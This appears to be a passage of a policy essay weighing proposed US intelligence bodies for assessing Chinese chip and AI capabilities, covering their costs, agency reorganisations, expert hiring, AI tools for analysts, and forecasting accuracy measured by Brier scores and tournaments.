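*The Case for an Economic Fusion Center to Prevent Strategic Surprise* (Tingle, 2025) proposes a National Economic Intelligence and Security Center. Tingle, who used to work in the Pentagon's intelligence office, is mainly worried about foreign influence in the American economy. One of his examples is Chinese-made cranes in American ports, some of which a House committee found to contain communications equipment that could be switched on remotely. His centre would track foreign ownership and warn of hidden control. It might discover that a Chinese state fund was behind a biotechnology start-up, but it would be less useful to an official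 who wanted to know how many AI chips SMIC can make.

Other designs concentrate on public material. In 2020 researchers at CSET called for a national centre, outside the intelligence community, to analyse foreign science and technology from open sources. Its staff would read the Chinese papers, patents and policy documents that intelligence agencies tend to treat as second best. The Special Competitive Studies Project wanted an open-source organisation that would cover every subject, and it described four possible forms:

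- An independent agency could work outside the intelligence community, with a small unit inside it to exchange material with the spy agencies. It would be freer to serve any department.
- A new intelligence agency, the community's nineteenth member, could send its staff on postings to the others. It would need about as much money and legal authority as the independent agency.
- A coordination office under the Director of National Intelligence would be cheaper. But it would depend on outside experts and borrowed analysts, and might never develop expertise of its own.
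- Existing analysts could simply use more open sources. This would need no new body, but it would leave nobody in charge of obtaining the material.

Obtaining this information has become a specialist's job. Some Chinese websites require a real name, a local telephone number or an identity number, and the project thought individual analysts shouldn't have to decide alone whether it was ethical to get round these requirements.

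In *Building the Analytic Capacity to Support Critical Technology Strategy* (2022), Erica Fuchs of Carnegie Mellon University proposes a small federal programme, with a large network of outside experts, to inform American officials' decisions about technology. For each question, the programme would assemble a team of engineers, economists and data scientists, usually for a year or two. Fuchs doesn't want it to monitor foreign industries permanently, because she fears that routine work would crowd out strategic questions. It would therefore be unlikely to notice a sudden rise in a Chinese plant's yield. But it could have found the chip designer who knew about Nvidia's built-in fuses, if someone had asked in time how companies might get round the 2022 export limits.

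Her design is also meant to make officials use the results. Earlier government reports listed "critical" technologies but had little effect on policy. Fuchs would require the heads of the departments involved to publish a plan for acting on each study, which puts more pressure on officials than any of the other designs does.

The National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research, paid for a one-year pilot. The network published its main report in 2023, with case studies on AI, semiconductors, medicines, and energy storage and critical materials. The pilot showed that researchers from many universities could work together on such questions within about a year. It could not show whether departments would have acted on the answers. The researchers argued for a permanent programme, from which they stood to benefit.

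In June 2023 Senators Michael Bennet, Todd Young and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create an Office of Global Competition Analysis, which would compare American technology with that of rivals such as China. The limits on collecting information about American companies make such comparisons awkward for intelligence agencies, but an office that could also use commercial data might be able to make them. Congress did not pass the bill before its term ended in January 2025.

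| Design | Home | Material | Main customers | Failure it would mainly address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Techno-Economic Intelligence Center | Undecided, with a smaller office at Commerce as the minimum | Intelligence, government data and commercial data | Officials, with warnings for companies | Analysis and delivery |
| CSET's science and technology centre | Outside the intelligence community | Open sources | Officials and researchers | Collection and analysis of public material |
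| Fuchs's programme | A federal agency or a government-funded research centre | Public, departmental and company data | Departments that take part in a study | Analysis and use |
| Office of Global Competition Analysis | The executive branch | Intelligence and commercial data | Policymakers | Analysis |
| Separate open-source agency | Inside or outside the intelligence community | Public and purchasable material on every subject | All agencies and, where possible, the public | Collection and delivery |

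### What they would cost

Fuchs gives the most detailed budget. Her network would start with $4 million to $5 million a year. A formal programme would then begin at $15 million and reach $50 million in its tenth year, when half the money would pay for outside research. She expected other agencies to provide about 60 per cent of the funding. At its largest the programme would employ about 50 people, all on temporary postings.

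At full size, Fuchs's programme would cost about 0.06 per cent of the government's request for its main intelligence budget in fiscal 2027. That request was $81.9 billion, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

A techno-economic centre would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year too. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on its 2025 reorganisation says that shrinking the office's counterproliferation centre would save about $29 million a year, and shrinking its cyber centre about $10 million. The centres' full budgets were presumably larger than these savings. An open-source centre with 100 new employees might cost $25 million at $250,000 each, plus whatever it paid for data. So money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. It would be much harder to find people who can read a Chinese paper on etching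 and tell whether the result matters.

### Inside or outside the intelligence community

An organisation inside the intelligence community can read agents' reports and intercepts and ask for more, but its staff need clearances and face the agencies' restrictions on talking to American companies. An organisation outside the community could much more easily call a toolmaker's engineer or hire a foreign-born researcher. But it wouldn't see the secret evidence, so it might spend months estimating something the NSA already knew.

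The Special Competitive Studies Project suggested employing people with and without clearances in the same organisation. That would work well for broad questions, but narrow ones could reveal classified information. If a cleared analyst learned from an intercept that one production line was in trouble and asked an uncleared colleague to look up spare-part orders for that line, the request would give away part of the secret.

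The project thinks people exaggerate the danger that internet searches will reveal what the agencies want to know, since think tanks and companies now research many of the same topics. This is convincing for a general search on Chinese lithography, but less so for a search about a particular factory the day after a secret meeting there.

### Secret or publishable

Publishing an assessment lets engineers outside the government correct it. It would also avoid much of the favouritism that worries critics of the CIA's briefings to AI companies, because a start-up could read the same report as OpenAI. The Open Source Center let outsiders read many of its translations until the end of 2013, when it closed the service, citing costs, copyright and the availability of other sources.

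The drawback is that Chinese officials can read the reports too, and might learn from them that a new export rule is coming. The government could reduce that risk by withholding anything about a pending decision.

Supporters of open-source work often cite an old estimate that more than 80 per cent of the information intelligence agencies need is public or for sale. Even if that is right, the rest may matter more, because it includes facts such as a chip plant's yield.

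### Central or embedded in departments

Suppose the government has 24 analysts who understand chipmaking, three in each of eight offices. If a new centre took half of them, its 12 analysts could include specialists in lithography, memory and packaging who could check one another's work. But each of the eight offices would keep only one or two. At the export-control bureau, a licensing official might lose the colleague who could tell her the same day whether an applicant's story made sense.

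Analysts who work alongside their customers also learn what those customers have to decide. This matters most at Commerce, which has had trouble getting its questions answered. A central team is better for questions that no single department is responsible for, such as whether China's chip industry could survive without foreign machines. The centre proposed by the Special Competitive Studies Project would lend some of its analysts to departments, which could provide both benefits if it had enough to lend.

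### Which past failures they could have prevented

The proposed organisations look most useful where the facts are available but nobody has put them together. For example, before officials approved the sales of tools to SMIC, an office that combined Commerce's files with outside expertise could have told them that the tools could also make newer chips, though the officials might have approved the sales anyway.

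DeepSeek is a good example of how an open-source centre could help. By the summer of 2024, the centre's staff could have read DeepSeek's paper on V2, compared it with American work and published an assessment. Officials from the outgoing and incoming administrations could then have read the same warning without security clearances.

The proposed organisations would have helped less with the dies that TSMC made for Huawei or with China's prototype EUV machine, because the decisive evidence was inside companies and laboratories. None of the proposed organisations would recruit agents or intercept messages. They could ask the CIA and the NSA to do so, but their requests would have to wait behind others.

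### The CIA's China and technology centres

The CIA created two relevant centres in October 2021. William Burns, then its director, said the China Mission Center would bring the whole agency's work on China together, according to the CIA. The second, the Transnational and Technology Mission Center, covered foreign technology alongside climate change and global health, CBS News reported.

The technology centre lasted about four years. In a reorganisation in October 2025, the CIA moved the centre's functions to other offices that did similar work, according to The Record's *CIA director quietly elevated agency’s cyber espionage division*. Ratcliffe also made the agency's cyber espionage division a mission centre. The division's head now reports directly to him, and it gets priority for money and staff.

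It is hard to tell how much was lost. The Record said the technology centre's purpose was to find new tools for CIA officers, whereas CBS listed foreign technological development among the centre's subjects. The analysts who followed foreign laboratories may have continued the same work elsewhere in the agency, and those who moved closer to its China specialists may have benefited. But they no longer have a centre whose chief can argue for them, even though Ratcliffe calls technology a top priority.

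The China centre has probably survived. Tingle wrote about it as a working organisation in June 2025, and it was not among the changes that The Record reported.

Ratcliffe also turned the CIA's digital directorate into a Directorate of Mission Systems, which he said has no open-source duties, according to The Record. The old directorate had housed the Open Source Enterprise. Separating open-source work from the people who run the computer networks could bring it more attention or leave it without a strong sponsor.

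### The Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technology

The existing body closest to the proposed techno-economic centre is the Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technology, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) created in 2023 with Casey Blackburn as its first head. ODNI's *Assistant DNI, Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technology (OESET)* says that he wanted to bring together the intelligence agencies, industry and departments such as Commerce so that officials could compare countries' strengths in new technologies.

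Little of its work is public. In July 2024 it joined other agencies in warning technology start-ups that foreign rivals might use American partners to hide their investments (ExecutiveGov, 2024). The advice is useful, but it is about protecting American firms. In June 2025 Tingle judged that the office lacked the staff, remit and money to combine intelligence from across the government. He recommended enlarging it and writing its powers into law instead of creating a new organisation.

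ODNI says the office has an "elevated role" under the Trump administration. It coordinates intelligence on AI, supply chains, sanctions and critical minerals. It also leads intelligence work on foreign investments in American companies, helps American trade negotiators, and contains IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence community. Investment reviews and trade talks have deadlines, so the more duties the office takes on, the more easily it could neglect the slow work of measuring foreign industries.

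The office survived the 2025 reorganisation. Gabbard's fact sheet did not list it for closure or cuts, and in June 2026 it was advertising for a deputy director, according to Careers in Government's *Deputy Director of the Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technologies* (2026). It is less clear how the cuts that followed the reorganisation affected it.

The Director's office as a whole had almost 2,000 employees in January 2025 and about 1,500 by that August, when Gabbard planned to cut another 200 jobs, according to Defense One's *ODNI to shrink further under new reorganization plan* (2025). If the 30 per cent cut that Pulte announced in July 2026 applied to the remaining 1,300, about 900 were left. Pulte called it the fifth and "near final" round of terminations but did not say how many people it affected, DiMolfetta reported.

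Some of the people who left were on loan from other agencies and were believed in June 2026 to have returned to them, according to *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Clayton has since asked some of those who lost their jobs to come back, starting with staff on loan, according to *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (Political Wire, 2026), which relayed an NBC News report.

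A new centre can assemble borrowed staff quickly, and they bring knowledge of their own agencies, but it can lose them just as quickly. If an office of 40 had borrowed 15 people, one order could remove more than a third of its staff. Fuchs's programme would face the same risk because all its staff would be temporary.

The Special Competitive Studies Project has itself moved towards using existing offices. Its memo for the incoming Trump administration, *Reimagining U.S. Intelligence for the AI Age*, proposed that the National Intelligence Council and the economic security office regularly compare American and foreign technology and report to Congress and the public every year. But both offices were part of an organisation that was about to shrink. The memo also proposed moving the CIA's Open Source Enterprise to the Director's office and adding at least 100 employees. The project argued that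 outsiders were already ahead of the agencies on Chinese chip production, citing, for example, the SemiAnalysis report on SMIC.

### What Congress has proposed

Congress sets rules for the agencies through an annual intelligence authorisation act. The Senate's version for fiscal 2026 included a Technology Bridge Fund of up to $75 million a year to help move promising prototypes into use, according to congress.wiki's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. The fund would get new tools to intelligence officers faster, but it wouldn't improve assessments of foreign companies.

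The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its bill for fiscal 2027 by 14 votes to 3, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The most relevant provision would require the Director of National Intelligence to analyse the risks of exporting AI technology at least 90 days before Commerce grants a licence. The analysis would go to the president and the congressional intelligence committees. If a similar rule had covered chipmaking tools in 2020, the Director would have had to assess in writing what SMIC could do with them before officials approved 188 licences.

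If Commerce granted 500 licences a year and each analysis took one analyst two weeks, the Director would need about 22 full-time analysts to comply with the rule. They would have to come from the small group who understand AI chips, and if hurried, they might copy paragraphs from one analysis to the next. The Director could avoid much of this by writing one analysis for many similar exports, if the final law allowed it.

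Another provision would set up a three-year trial in which the NSA shares intelligence and threat information with leading AI developers. The bill would also create a counterintelligence office at Commerce, which would help protect the department from spies but might not help it learn more about Chinese industry.

The AI provisions would not establish a centre to assess foreign companies. Other parts of the bill would abolish several existing bodies, including the intelligence community's Innovation Unit and the National Intelligence Management Council, which Blackburn once chaired. The bill would also bar the Director's office from using one of its main accounts to support joint analysis by any non-profit that takes money from a foreign government, though some governments are exempt. That could make it harder to build a network of outside experts, since many think tanks have foreign donors.

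The House Intelligence Committee approved its own bill in July 2026. Its chairman, Rick Crawford, said the bill had "a particularly strong focus on the global AI race" (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). It would greatly increase spending on intelligence officers' access to the most advanced AI models, ExecutiveGov reported. It would also create a chief AI officer for the intelligence community and require agencies to show how they pay for open-source work, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The spending figures would help anyone weighing a separate open-source agency, because outsiders can't currently tell how much the agencies spend or how often they buy the same data twice.

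### The case against new organisations

New centres can duplicate existing work. Gabbard's office gave this reason for folding three centres, on foreign influence, weapons proliferation and cyber threats, into other parts of the organisation in 2025. It said that the National Intelligence Council, among others, already followed the same subjects, but the fact sheet gives no example of two offices writing the same report. The estimated savings from the three centres are $46 million a year, less than 7 per cent of the $700 million that Gabbard promised.

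Some duplication is also worth funding. If the Energy Department had left the analysis of Iraq's aluminium tubes to another agency, perhaps nobody would have written the dissent that turned out to be right. Two teams that independently estimate a Chinese plant's yield may also catch each other's mistakes. Duplication is wasteful when both teams work from the same few reports and reach the same conclusion for the same reasons.

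A lack of authority is a bigger problem. A centre may know which fact is missing, but the CIA decides which engineer to approach, and the NSA decides which messages its linguists translate first. Without some power over those choices, the centre could only send in requests, as other offices already do.

Supporters of a techno-economic centre often point to the National Counterterrorism Center, which the government created after the September 11 attacks to combine intelligence from many agencies. The House Intelligence Committee found that terrorism was the only subject on which the agencies had fully achieved the cooperation Congress wanted, which gives this model some support. But the counterterrorism centre had advantages that a techno-economic centre would lack. Presidents asked about terrorism every day, money was plentiful, and any agency that held back a report before an attack could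 expect public blame.

Open-source intelligence is a more discouraging precedent. The 2005 commission on weapons of mass destruction complained that no organisation collected and processed the world's public information for analysts. The government set up the Open Source Center that year. By 2022, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project, collection had received less attention, the computer systems were awkward and excessive security rules kept analysts from using the material. The project proposed creating another open-source organisation.

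Supporters could reply that the first one failed because it belonged to the CIA, where secret sources carry more prestige. Opponents could say that a separate agency would have the same bad software and security rules. Both explanations fit what happened, but the opponents' explanation is easier to test, since the CIA could fix the software and relax the rules before a new agency is created.

An office that belongs to no department can criticise all of them, but it may have nobody to defend it when the budget is short. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote public reports on scientific questions for Congress from 1972 until 1995, when Congress closed it to save money. Fuchs notes that its final budget was equivalent to about $50 million in 2022, the same as her programme at full size.

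The counterproliferation centre had the opposite problem, a mission that grew too wide. The government founded it in 2005 to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction and added biosecurity during the pandemic. In 2025 Gabbard's office cited global health, which it considered outside its core mission, as one reason to shrink the centre. The mission of a techno-economic centre could easily grow too wide as well. To win support from several departments, its founders might add ports, minerals, investment screening and biotechnology to its duties, until its few chip specialists spent most of their time on other subjects.

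Tingle supports a new centre but also warns that it could be vulnerable to political pressure. In 2025 a political appointee in the Director's office asked analysts to "rethink" an assessment that contradicted White House policy. If one centre produced the government's main estimate of Chinese chip output, an official who disliked the number would need to pressure only that centre. Pressure would be harder to apply to several agencies working separately.

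Reorganisation can also take the place of better analysis, because a director can announce a new centre within months of taking office, while analysts need years to build expertise. It takes up analysts' time as well. If 50 analysts each lose six weeks to new managers, computer accounts and office moves, the government loses 300 weeks of work, or more than six analysts' work for a year. Some of this effort may bring no lasting benefit. Palmer reported that Clayton dissolved a declassification team that Gabbard had recently created.

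The agencies could test part of the argument for a separate open-source agency before creating one. The Special Competitive Studies Project suggested small "Tiger Teams". Some would work on hard intelligence problems using only public and commercial information, and others would compare such information with classified reports. For example, one team could estimate Huawei's output of AI chips without using classified information. Another could compare that estimate with the classified one and, once better evidence arrived, check which was closer. If the open-source teams usually did as well, the case for a separate agency would be much stronger. If they did badly, the agencies could learn from their mistakes which facts they need spies to collect.

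## Technical staff, AI tools and tests of forecasting accuracy

Estimating how many AI chips China can make requires a team, because no single expert knows enough. The team would include two or three process engineers, since someone who has spent ten years on etching may know little about packaging. They would judge whether a plant could reach a reported yield with the machines it owns. A team that follows AI would need researchers who have trained large models and can spot what a rival's technical report leaves out.

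The team members who read Chinese sources have to know the chip industry as well as the language. Chinese engineers use *liupian* for making the first trial chips from a new design, but a general translator might think the chip was already in normal production. *Channeng* means capacity and *chanliang* means output, so a careless reader who confused them could overestimate how many wafers a plant had processed.

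An industry economist would study prices, subsidies and stockpiles, and work out how long a company could afford to lose money on each chip. The team would also need collectors, such as a CIA case officer and an NSA specialist in intercepts, who know what a source could realistically find out and can turn a gap in the estimate into a precise request. Twelve people at $250,000 each would cost $3 million a year, though some engineers would want higher pay.

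### Ways to hire technical experts

| Route | Pay | Wait before secret work | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent post with special pay | Above the usual federal cap, below industry | Full vetting | Shares in a former employer |
| Fixed term | Much the same | Full vetting | Hope of returning to a former employer |
| Cleared reserve | A daily fee | Short, after the first vetting | Current employer |
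| National laboratory | The laboratory's own salaries | Short for staff with clearances | The laboratory's wish for research money |
| Contract with a private analyst | The contract price | None for public material | Other clients, including investors |

Congress already lets agencies pay some scientists and engineers above the normal scale. But a cabinet secretary earned $250,600 in 2025, and Congress is unlikely to let an agency pay an engineer several times that. Someone who earns $600,000 in industry would take a pay cut of about $350,000 a year even at a cabinet secretary's salary.

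More people might accept such a loss for a few years. The Special Competitive Studies Project wants agencies to offer researchers contracts of two to five years, and afterwards let them keep their clearances and give advice when needed. Slow vetting could use up much of the shorter contracts. An engineer hired for two years would lose more than half her term if her clearance took 411 days, the average before the recent improvements.

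Once an engineer is in the reserve, she could answer a question within days. She would still work for a company with its own interests, so an agency should also ask a second engineer whose employer has different interests. For example, it could consult one engineer from a toolmaker that wants looser export rules and another from a chipmaker that fears Chinese competition.

The technology subcommittee of the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence recommended using the national laboratories more. Scientists at three of them, Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Berkeley, worked on EUV lithography in the 1990s, so they would be obvious people to ask about the Shenzhen prototype, though they may know less about running a factory at high yield. A laboratory seeking money for chip research also benefits if China looks strong.

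Private analysts can start immediately, but they may learn something valuable from the government's questions. If an agency suddenly orders a study of the Chinese memory maker CXMT, the analyst may guess that new controls are coming and tell investors. The contract would have to forbid sharing such information.

The subcommittee also asked agencies to reconsider whether everyone on their staff needs a clearance. A reader of Chinese who works only on published papers could start without waiting for one. The best mix is probably a permanent core of readers, economists and collectors, with a larger reserve of engineers and AI researchers, because their knowledge goes out of date if they leave industry for long.

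### What AI does for analysts

A language model can draft a translation of a Chinese paper in about a minute, and it can find papers by meaning even when the analyst doesn't know the right Chinese keyword. Suppose researchers publish 5,000 relevant papers in a year. An analyst who reads 20 a day would need 250 working days to read them all, but only ten if a model picked out the best 200.

An analyst could also ask an AI model to write a program that runs the chip-output formula thousands of times with different yields, wafer numbers and memory supplies. The results would show which unknown affects the estimate most, and she could run the program again whenever a new report arrived.

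Searches for rare clues still produce many false leads. Suppose a tool screens 200,000 job advertisements for signs of secret EUV work, and 40 of them contain real ones. If the tool catches 90 per cent of those 40 and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest, it will produce 36 real leads and about 1,000 false ones. An engineer would have to check all of these leads, and would not see the four relevant advertisements that the tool missed.

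A translation tool that confuses capacity with output could repeat the error in thousands of documents, and a chatbot may attribute a figure to a paper that doesn't contain it. An analyst can catch both errors by checking the original, but only if someone on the team reads Chinese. If several agencies use the same model, they may all repeat its mistake and then treat their agreement as confirmation.

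Thomas Mulligan's 2026 article in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* recommends using AI to check whether agents are reliable. Software could compare an agent's reports with thousands of other documents and look for contradictions. But it might miss the AI-written fabrications that worry Mulligan, because a false story built from public documents will agree with those documents. A better check would focus on details that were not public when the agent reported them and that the agency could confirm later.

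### How the CIA buys AI tools

Before CIA officers can use a new program on a secret network, the agency has to vet the seller, agree a contract and authorise the software to run there. On 9 February 2026 the CIA announced changes meant to shorten this process. It is centralising its checks on sellers and simplifying how it authorises software, and it promised clearer ways to bring in prototypes quickly. Washington Technology's *CIA announces new acquisition framework to speed tech adoption* (2026) reported that Efstathia Fragogiannis, the agency's new procurement chief, would lead the work. She previously worked at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

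Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency was forming partnerships with companies in fields such as AI and microchips, according to Bloomberg Government's *CIA Looks to Speed Up Access to New Tech* (2026). The announcement did not give past approval times or estimate how much time the changes would save.

If approving an AI model takes a year, a CIA analyst may end up with a worse one than a Chinese engineer can download free, because the best open-weight models have recently been about four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The Special Competitive Studies Project blames "self-imposed red tape" for much of the delay and wants agencies to make more use of contracts outside the normal purchasing rules, especially with smaller companies.

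Faster approval also leaves less time to find a tool's faults. The CIA could reduce that risk by having each new tool translate the same 100 papers on computer chips, then counting serious errors against existing correct translations. It could similarly test forecasts by comparing them with what happened.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

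$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *f* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25.

Suppose two analysts answer three questions in January 2027. The outcomes are invented.

| Question | Outcome | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a published teardown find a 5-nanometre SMIC chip in a product on sale by 30 June 2027? | Yes | 0.70 | 0.95 |
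| Will CAISI, by 31 December 2027, put a Chinese model less than four months behind the American frontier? | No | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Will a Chinese company announce the delivery of an EUV machine to a customer by 31 December 2027? | No | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Analyst A's squared errors are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.063. Analyst B was closer on the first and third questions, but her confident mistake on the second raises her average to 0.272, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by answering 50 per cent every time.

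The score rewards honesty. If an analyst really believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *q*, the score she should expect is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. The reward for small improvements in honesty is slight, though. The imagined analyst who privately put the chance of a doubled yield at 57 per cent would expect a score of 0.245 if she reported that, and 0.250 if she said 50. A sentence saying that yield "may be improving" would get no score at all.

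The score also penalizes false alarms and missed developments equally, so officials still have to weigh the consequences of each when they decide whether to act.

### Tests of intelligence forecasts

Canadian analysts did well on this measure. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that one intelligence unit made between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability, and experts later judged the outcomes. The average Brier score was 0.074, and 94 per cent of the forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent.

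The score has three parts:

$$0.074 = 0.240 - 0.182 + 0.016$$

Someone who gave every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.240. The analysts improved on that by 0.182 because they could tell likely events from unlikely ones. They lost 0.016 because their probabilities were somewhat off, mostly because the analysts were underconfident. Mandel and Barnes found that changing forecasts of 75 per cent to 90, and adjusting others similarly, cut the average gap between forecasts and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. But they chose the adjustment after seeing the outcomes, so it may work less well on new forecasts.

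Some of the forecasts were probably easy, such as one that two countries were very unlikely to start a war within six months. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts had unclear outcomes, and Mandel and Barnes left these out of the main result. When they counted them as partly right, partly wrong or unknown, the score rose only to 0.090.

American agencies used a different test, a prediction market launched in 2010 on a classified network. Analysts traded shares in future events using points instead of money. If a share pays one point when an event happens, a price of 0.60 implies a probability of about 60 per cent. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people.

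Two researchers later compared the market with the agencies' normal reports. They turned statements from 41 reports into 99 questions and posted them on the market. Because the reports had few numbers, five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. The market's probabilities were off by 30 percentage points on average, and those the analysts inferred from the reports were off by 42.

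The research consultancy Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, notes Mandel's objection that the reports' apparent accuracy depended heavily on how good the readers were at forecasting. The researchers replied that the readers' own opinions explained only about 12 per cent of the variation in how they interpreted the reports.

The comparison may therefore be unfair to the people who wrote the reports, but it showed that readers can disagree widely about how likely a report says an event is. At least two people estimated the implied probability for 83 of the questions, and on 22 of these their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more. An official who reads "we cannot rule out" a Chinese breakthrough could have the same trouble judging how likely it is.

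The prediction market had little influence. Samotin and colleagues report that analysts cited it in only 10 to 20 finished assessments in all the time it ran. The National Intelligence Council took it over for a while, then returned it to IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies and did not see running a permanent service as part of its job. Funding ended in 2020.

The researchers asked 25 officials who knew about such projects how to turn them into permanent programmes. The researchers linked 60 per cent of the answers to office politics, 56 per cent to a lack of interest in probabilities and 48 per cent to doubts about the method's accuracy or ignorance of it. Only 8 per cent concerned difficulty of use. These officials may not have been typical, but their answers suggest that better software would not have saved the market.

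### The ACE tournament and SciCast

Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA also ran a public forecasting tournament, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). Five research teams recruited thousands of people to answer about 100 questions a year on politics, economics and conflict. An independent evaluator compared the teams' daily forecasts with a simple average of a separate group's answers, according to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study. After two years, one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, had improved on that average by about 70 per cent, more than the other four teams' improvements combined.

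Its leaders, the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, gave participants a one-hour online class that improved their accuracy by about 10 per cent. They put people into teams and gave more weight to forecasts from those with good records. They also pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 100 per cent, which makes sense when each person has different information. For example, if five people each put a plant's chance of success at 70 per cent for different reasons, someone who knew all five reasons might say 90.

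*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made over two years of the tournament. The participants were amateurs in that forecasting was not their job, but they were more intelligent and knew more about politics than the general population.

Few of the tournament's questions concerned technology, so IARPA also funded SciCast, a public prediction market on science and technology that George Mason University ran from 2013 to 2015. More than 10,000 people joined and the market covered over 700 questions, according to IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)*. Independent testers found that it beat existing benchmarks by "up to 40%", which is its best result rather than its average.

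The questions included when someone would demonstrate a working graphene antenna and how much Google Glass would cost. Answering them was poor practice for estimating a secretive factory's yield, but SciCast showed that scientists would make technology forecasts with specific dates. It also showed that such questions are hard to write. In 2014 the market put the chance that Amazon would use drones for commercial deliveries by the end of 2017 at slightly over 50 per cent, according to George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts on science and technology events and innovations* (2014). Amazon made a trial delivery to a customer in England in 2016 but did not start regular service until years later, so whether the forecast was right depends on whether the trial counts as commercial.

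### Did amateurs beat analysts with secret information?

In November 2013 the columnist David Ignatius wrote in the Washington Post that the best outside forecasters had beaten intelligence analysts with access to intercepts by about 30 per cent. Many people have since cited the claim as proof that secrets and expertise add little.

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the winning team. They say the team's best method was 34.7 per cent more accurate than the analysts' secret market on 139 questions. That method combined forecasts from ordinary participants with those from "superforecasters", the small group with the best records. Good Judgment has no data directly comparing superforecasters with the analysts.

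Arb found that much of the advantage came from the way the team combined its forecasts. Outsiders using a prediction market did about as well as analysts using their own. A simple average of the outsiders' forecasts was notably worse. Agencies could therefore get much of the benefit by combining their own analysts' forecasts with the team's mathematical method.

The analysts also chose which questions to answer, so some may have been forecasting outside their own fields. The questions were mainly geopolitical, and intercepted communications may reveal little about whether a president will survive a future crisis. Secret sources are more useful for finding out a chip plant's current yield, because an agent with the right spreadsheet would have a more accurate figure than any outsider.

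Technical experts may have a larger advantage on AI than on politics, though Arb gave this only a 40 per cent chance of being true. One later test found no such advantage. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered superforecasters and specialists to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. An agency could combine technical and forecasting skills by teaching engineers to forecast, since forecasting takes far less time to learn than running a chip plant.

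### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on standard questions. ForecastBench, the main continuous test, takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases, according to Epoch AI. In spring 2026 superforecasters still led the best models by 70.6 to 67.9 on its 100-point scale, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. By July the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer find a statistically significant gap between superforecasters and several AI systems.

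Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems were competing against human forecasts from 2024. A live contest at the forecasting site Metaculus largely resolves that objection. In summer 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), compared with 20 points a year earlier. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

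An agency could use AI forecasting systems to forecast hundreds of questions every night, far more cheaply than by hiring a panel of people. But these systems have done well mainly where public information is good. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 human and AI forecasters on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the market prices they received with the questions, and no market price exists for the yield of a secret production line.

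Export-control officials also need conditional forecasts, such as how much SMIC's output would fall if Washington banned the sale of spare parts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such forecasts among the problems researchers still have to test. They are hard to score because Washington can carry out only one policy at a time. If it bans the parts, nobody will see how much SMIC would have produced with them.

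### What accuracy scores leave out

Many important technology questions take years to answer. A forecast that China will make commercial chips with its own EUV machines by 2030 may not be scored until 2031, and by then the analyst who made it has probably changed jobs. Good Judgment notes in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest deadlines, so even the results for AI forecasters are weak evidence of long-term accuracy.

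Comparing analysts' average Brier scores is fair only if they answered the same questions, because an analyst can improve her average by answering easy ones. If she gives a 2 per cent chance to 45 events that don't happen and 50 per cent to five hard questions, her score is about 0.025. A colleague who answers only the five hard questions and scores 0.16 has shown more skill, because the first analyst scored 0.25 on those five.

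Differences in question difficulty can also distort comparisons between studies. The Metaculus forecasts examined in *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* scored 0.182 on yes-or-no questions about AI, much worse than the Canadian analysts' 0.074. The Canadians weren't necessarily better forecasters, because the AI questions may have been harder.

A good overall record can also hide poor forecasting on the subjects that matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million forecasts, which generally matched how often events happened but were biased in some highly consequential areas.

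Strategic warning also depends on someone asking the right question. A team could have forecast SMIC's output accurately in 2024, and earned an excellent Brier score, without asking whether a laboratory in Shenzhen was about to produce EUV light.

### A scored programme on foreign chips and AI

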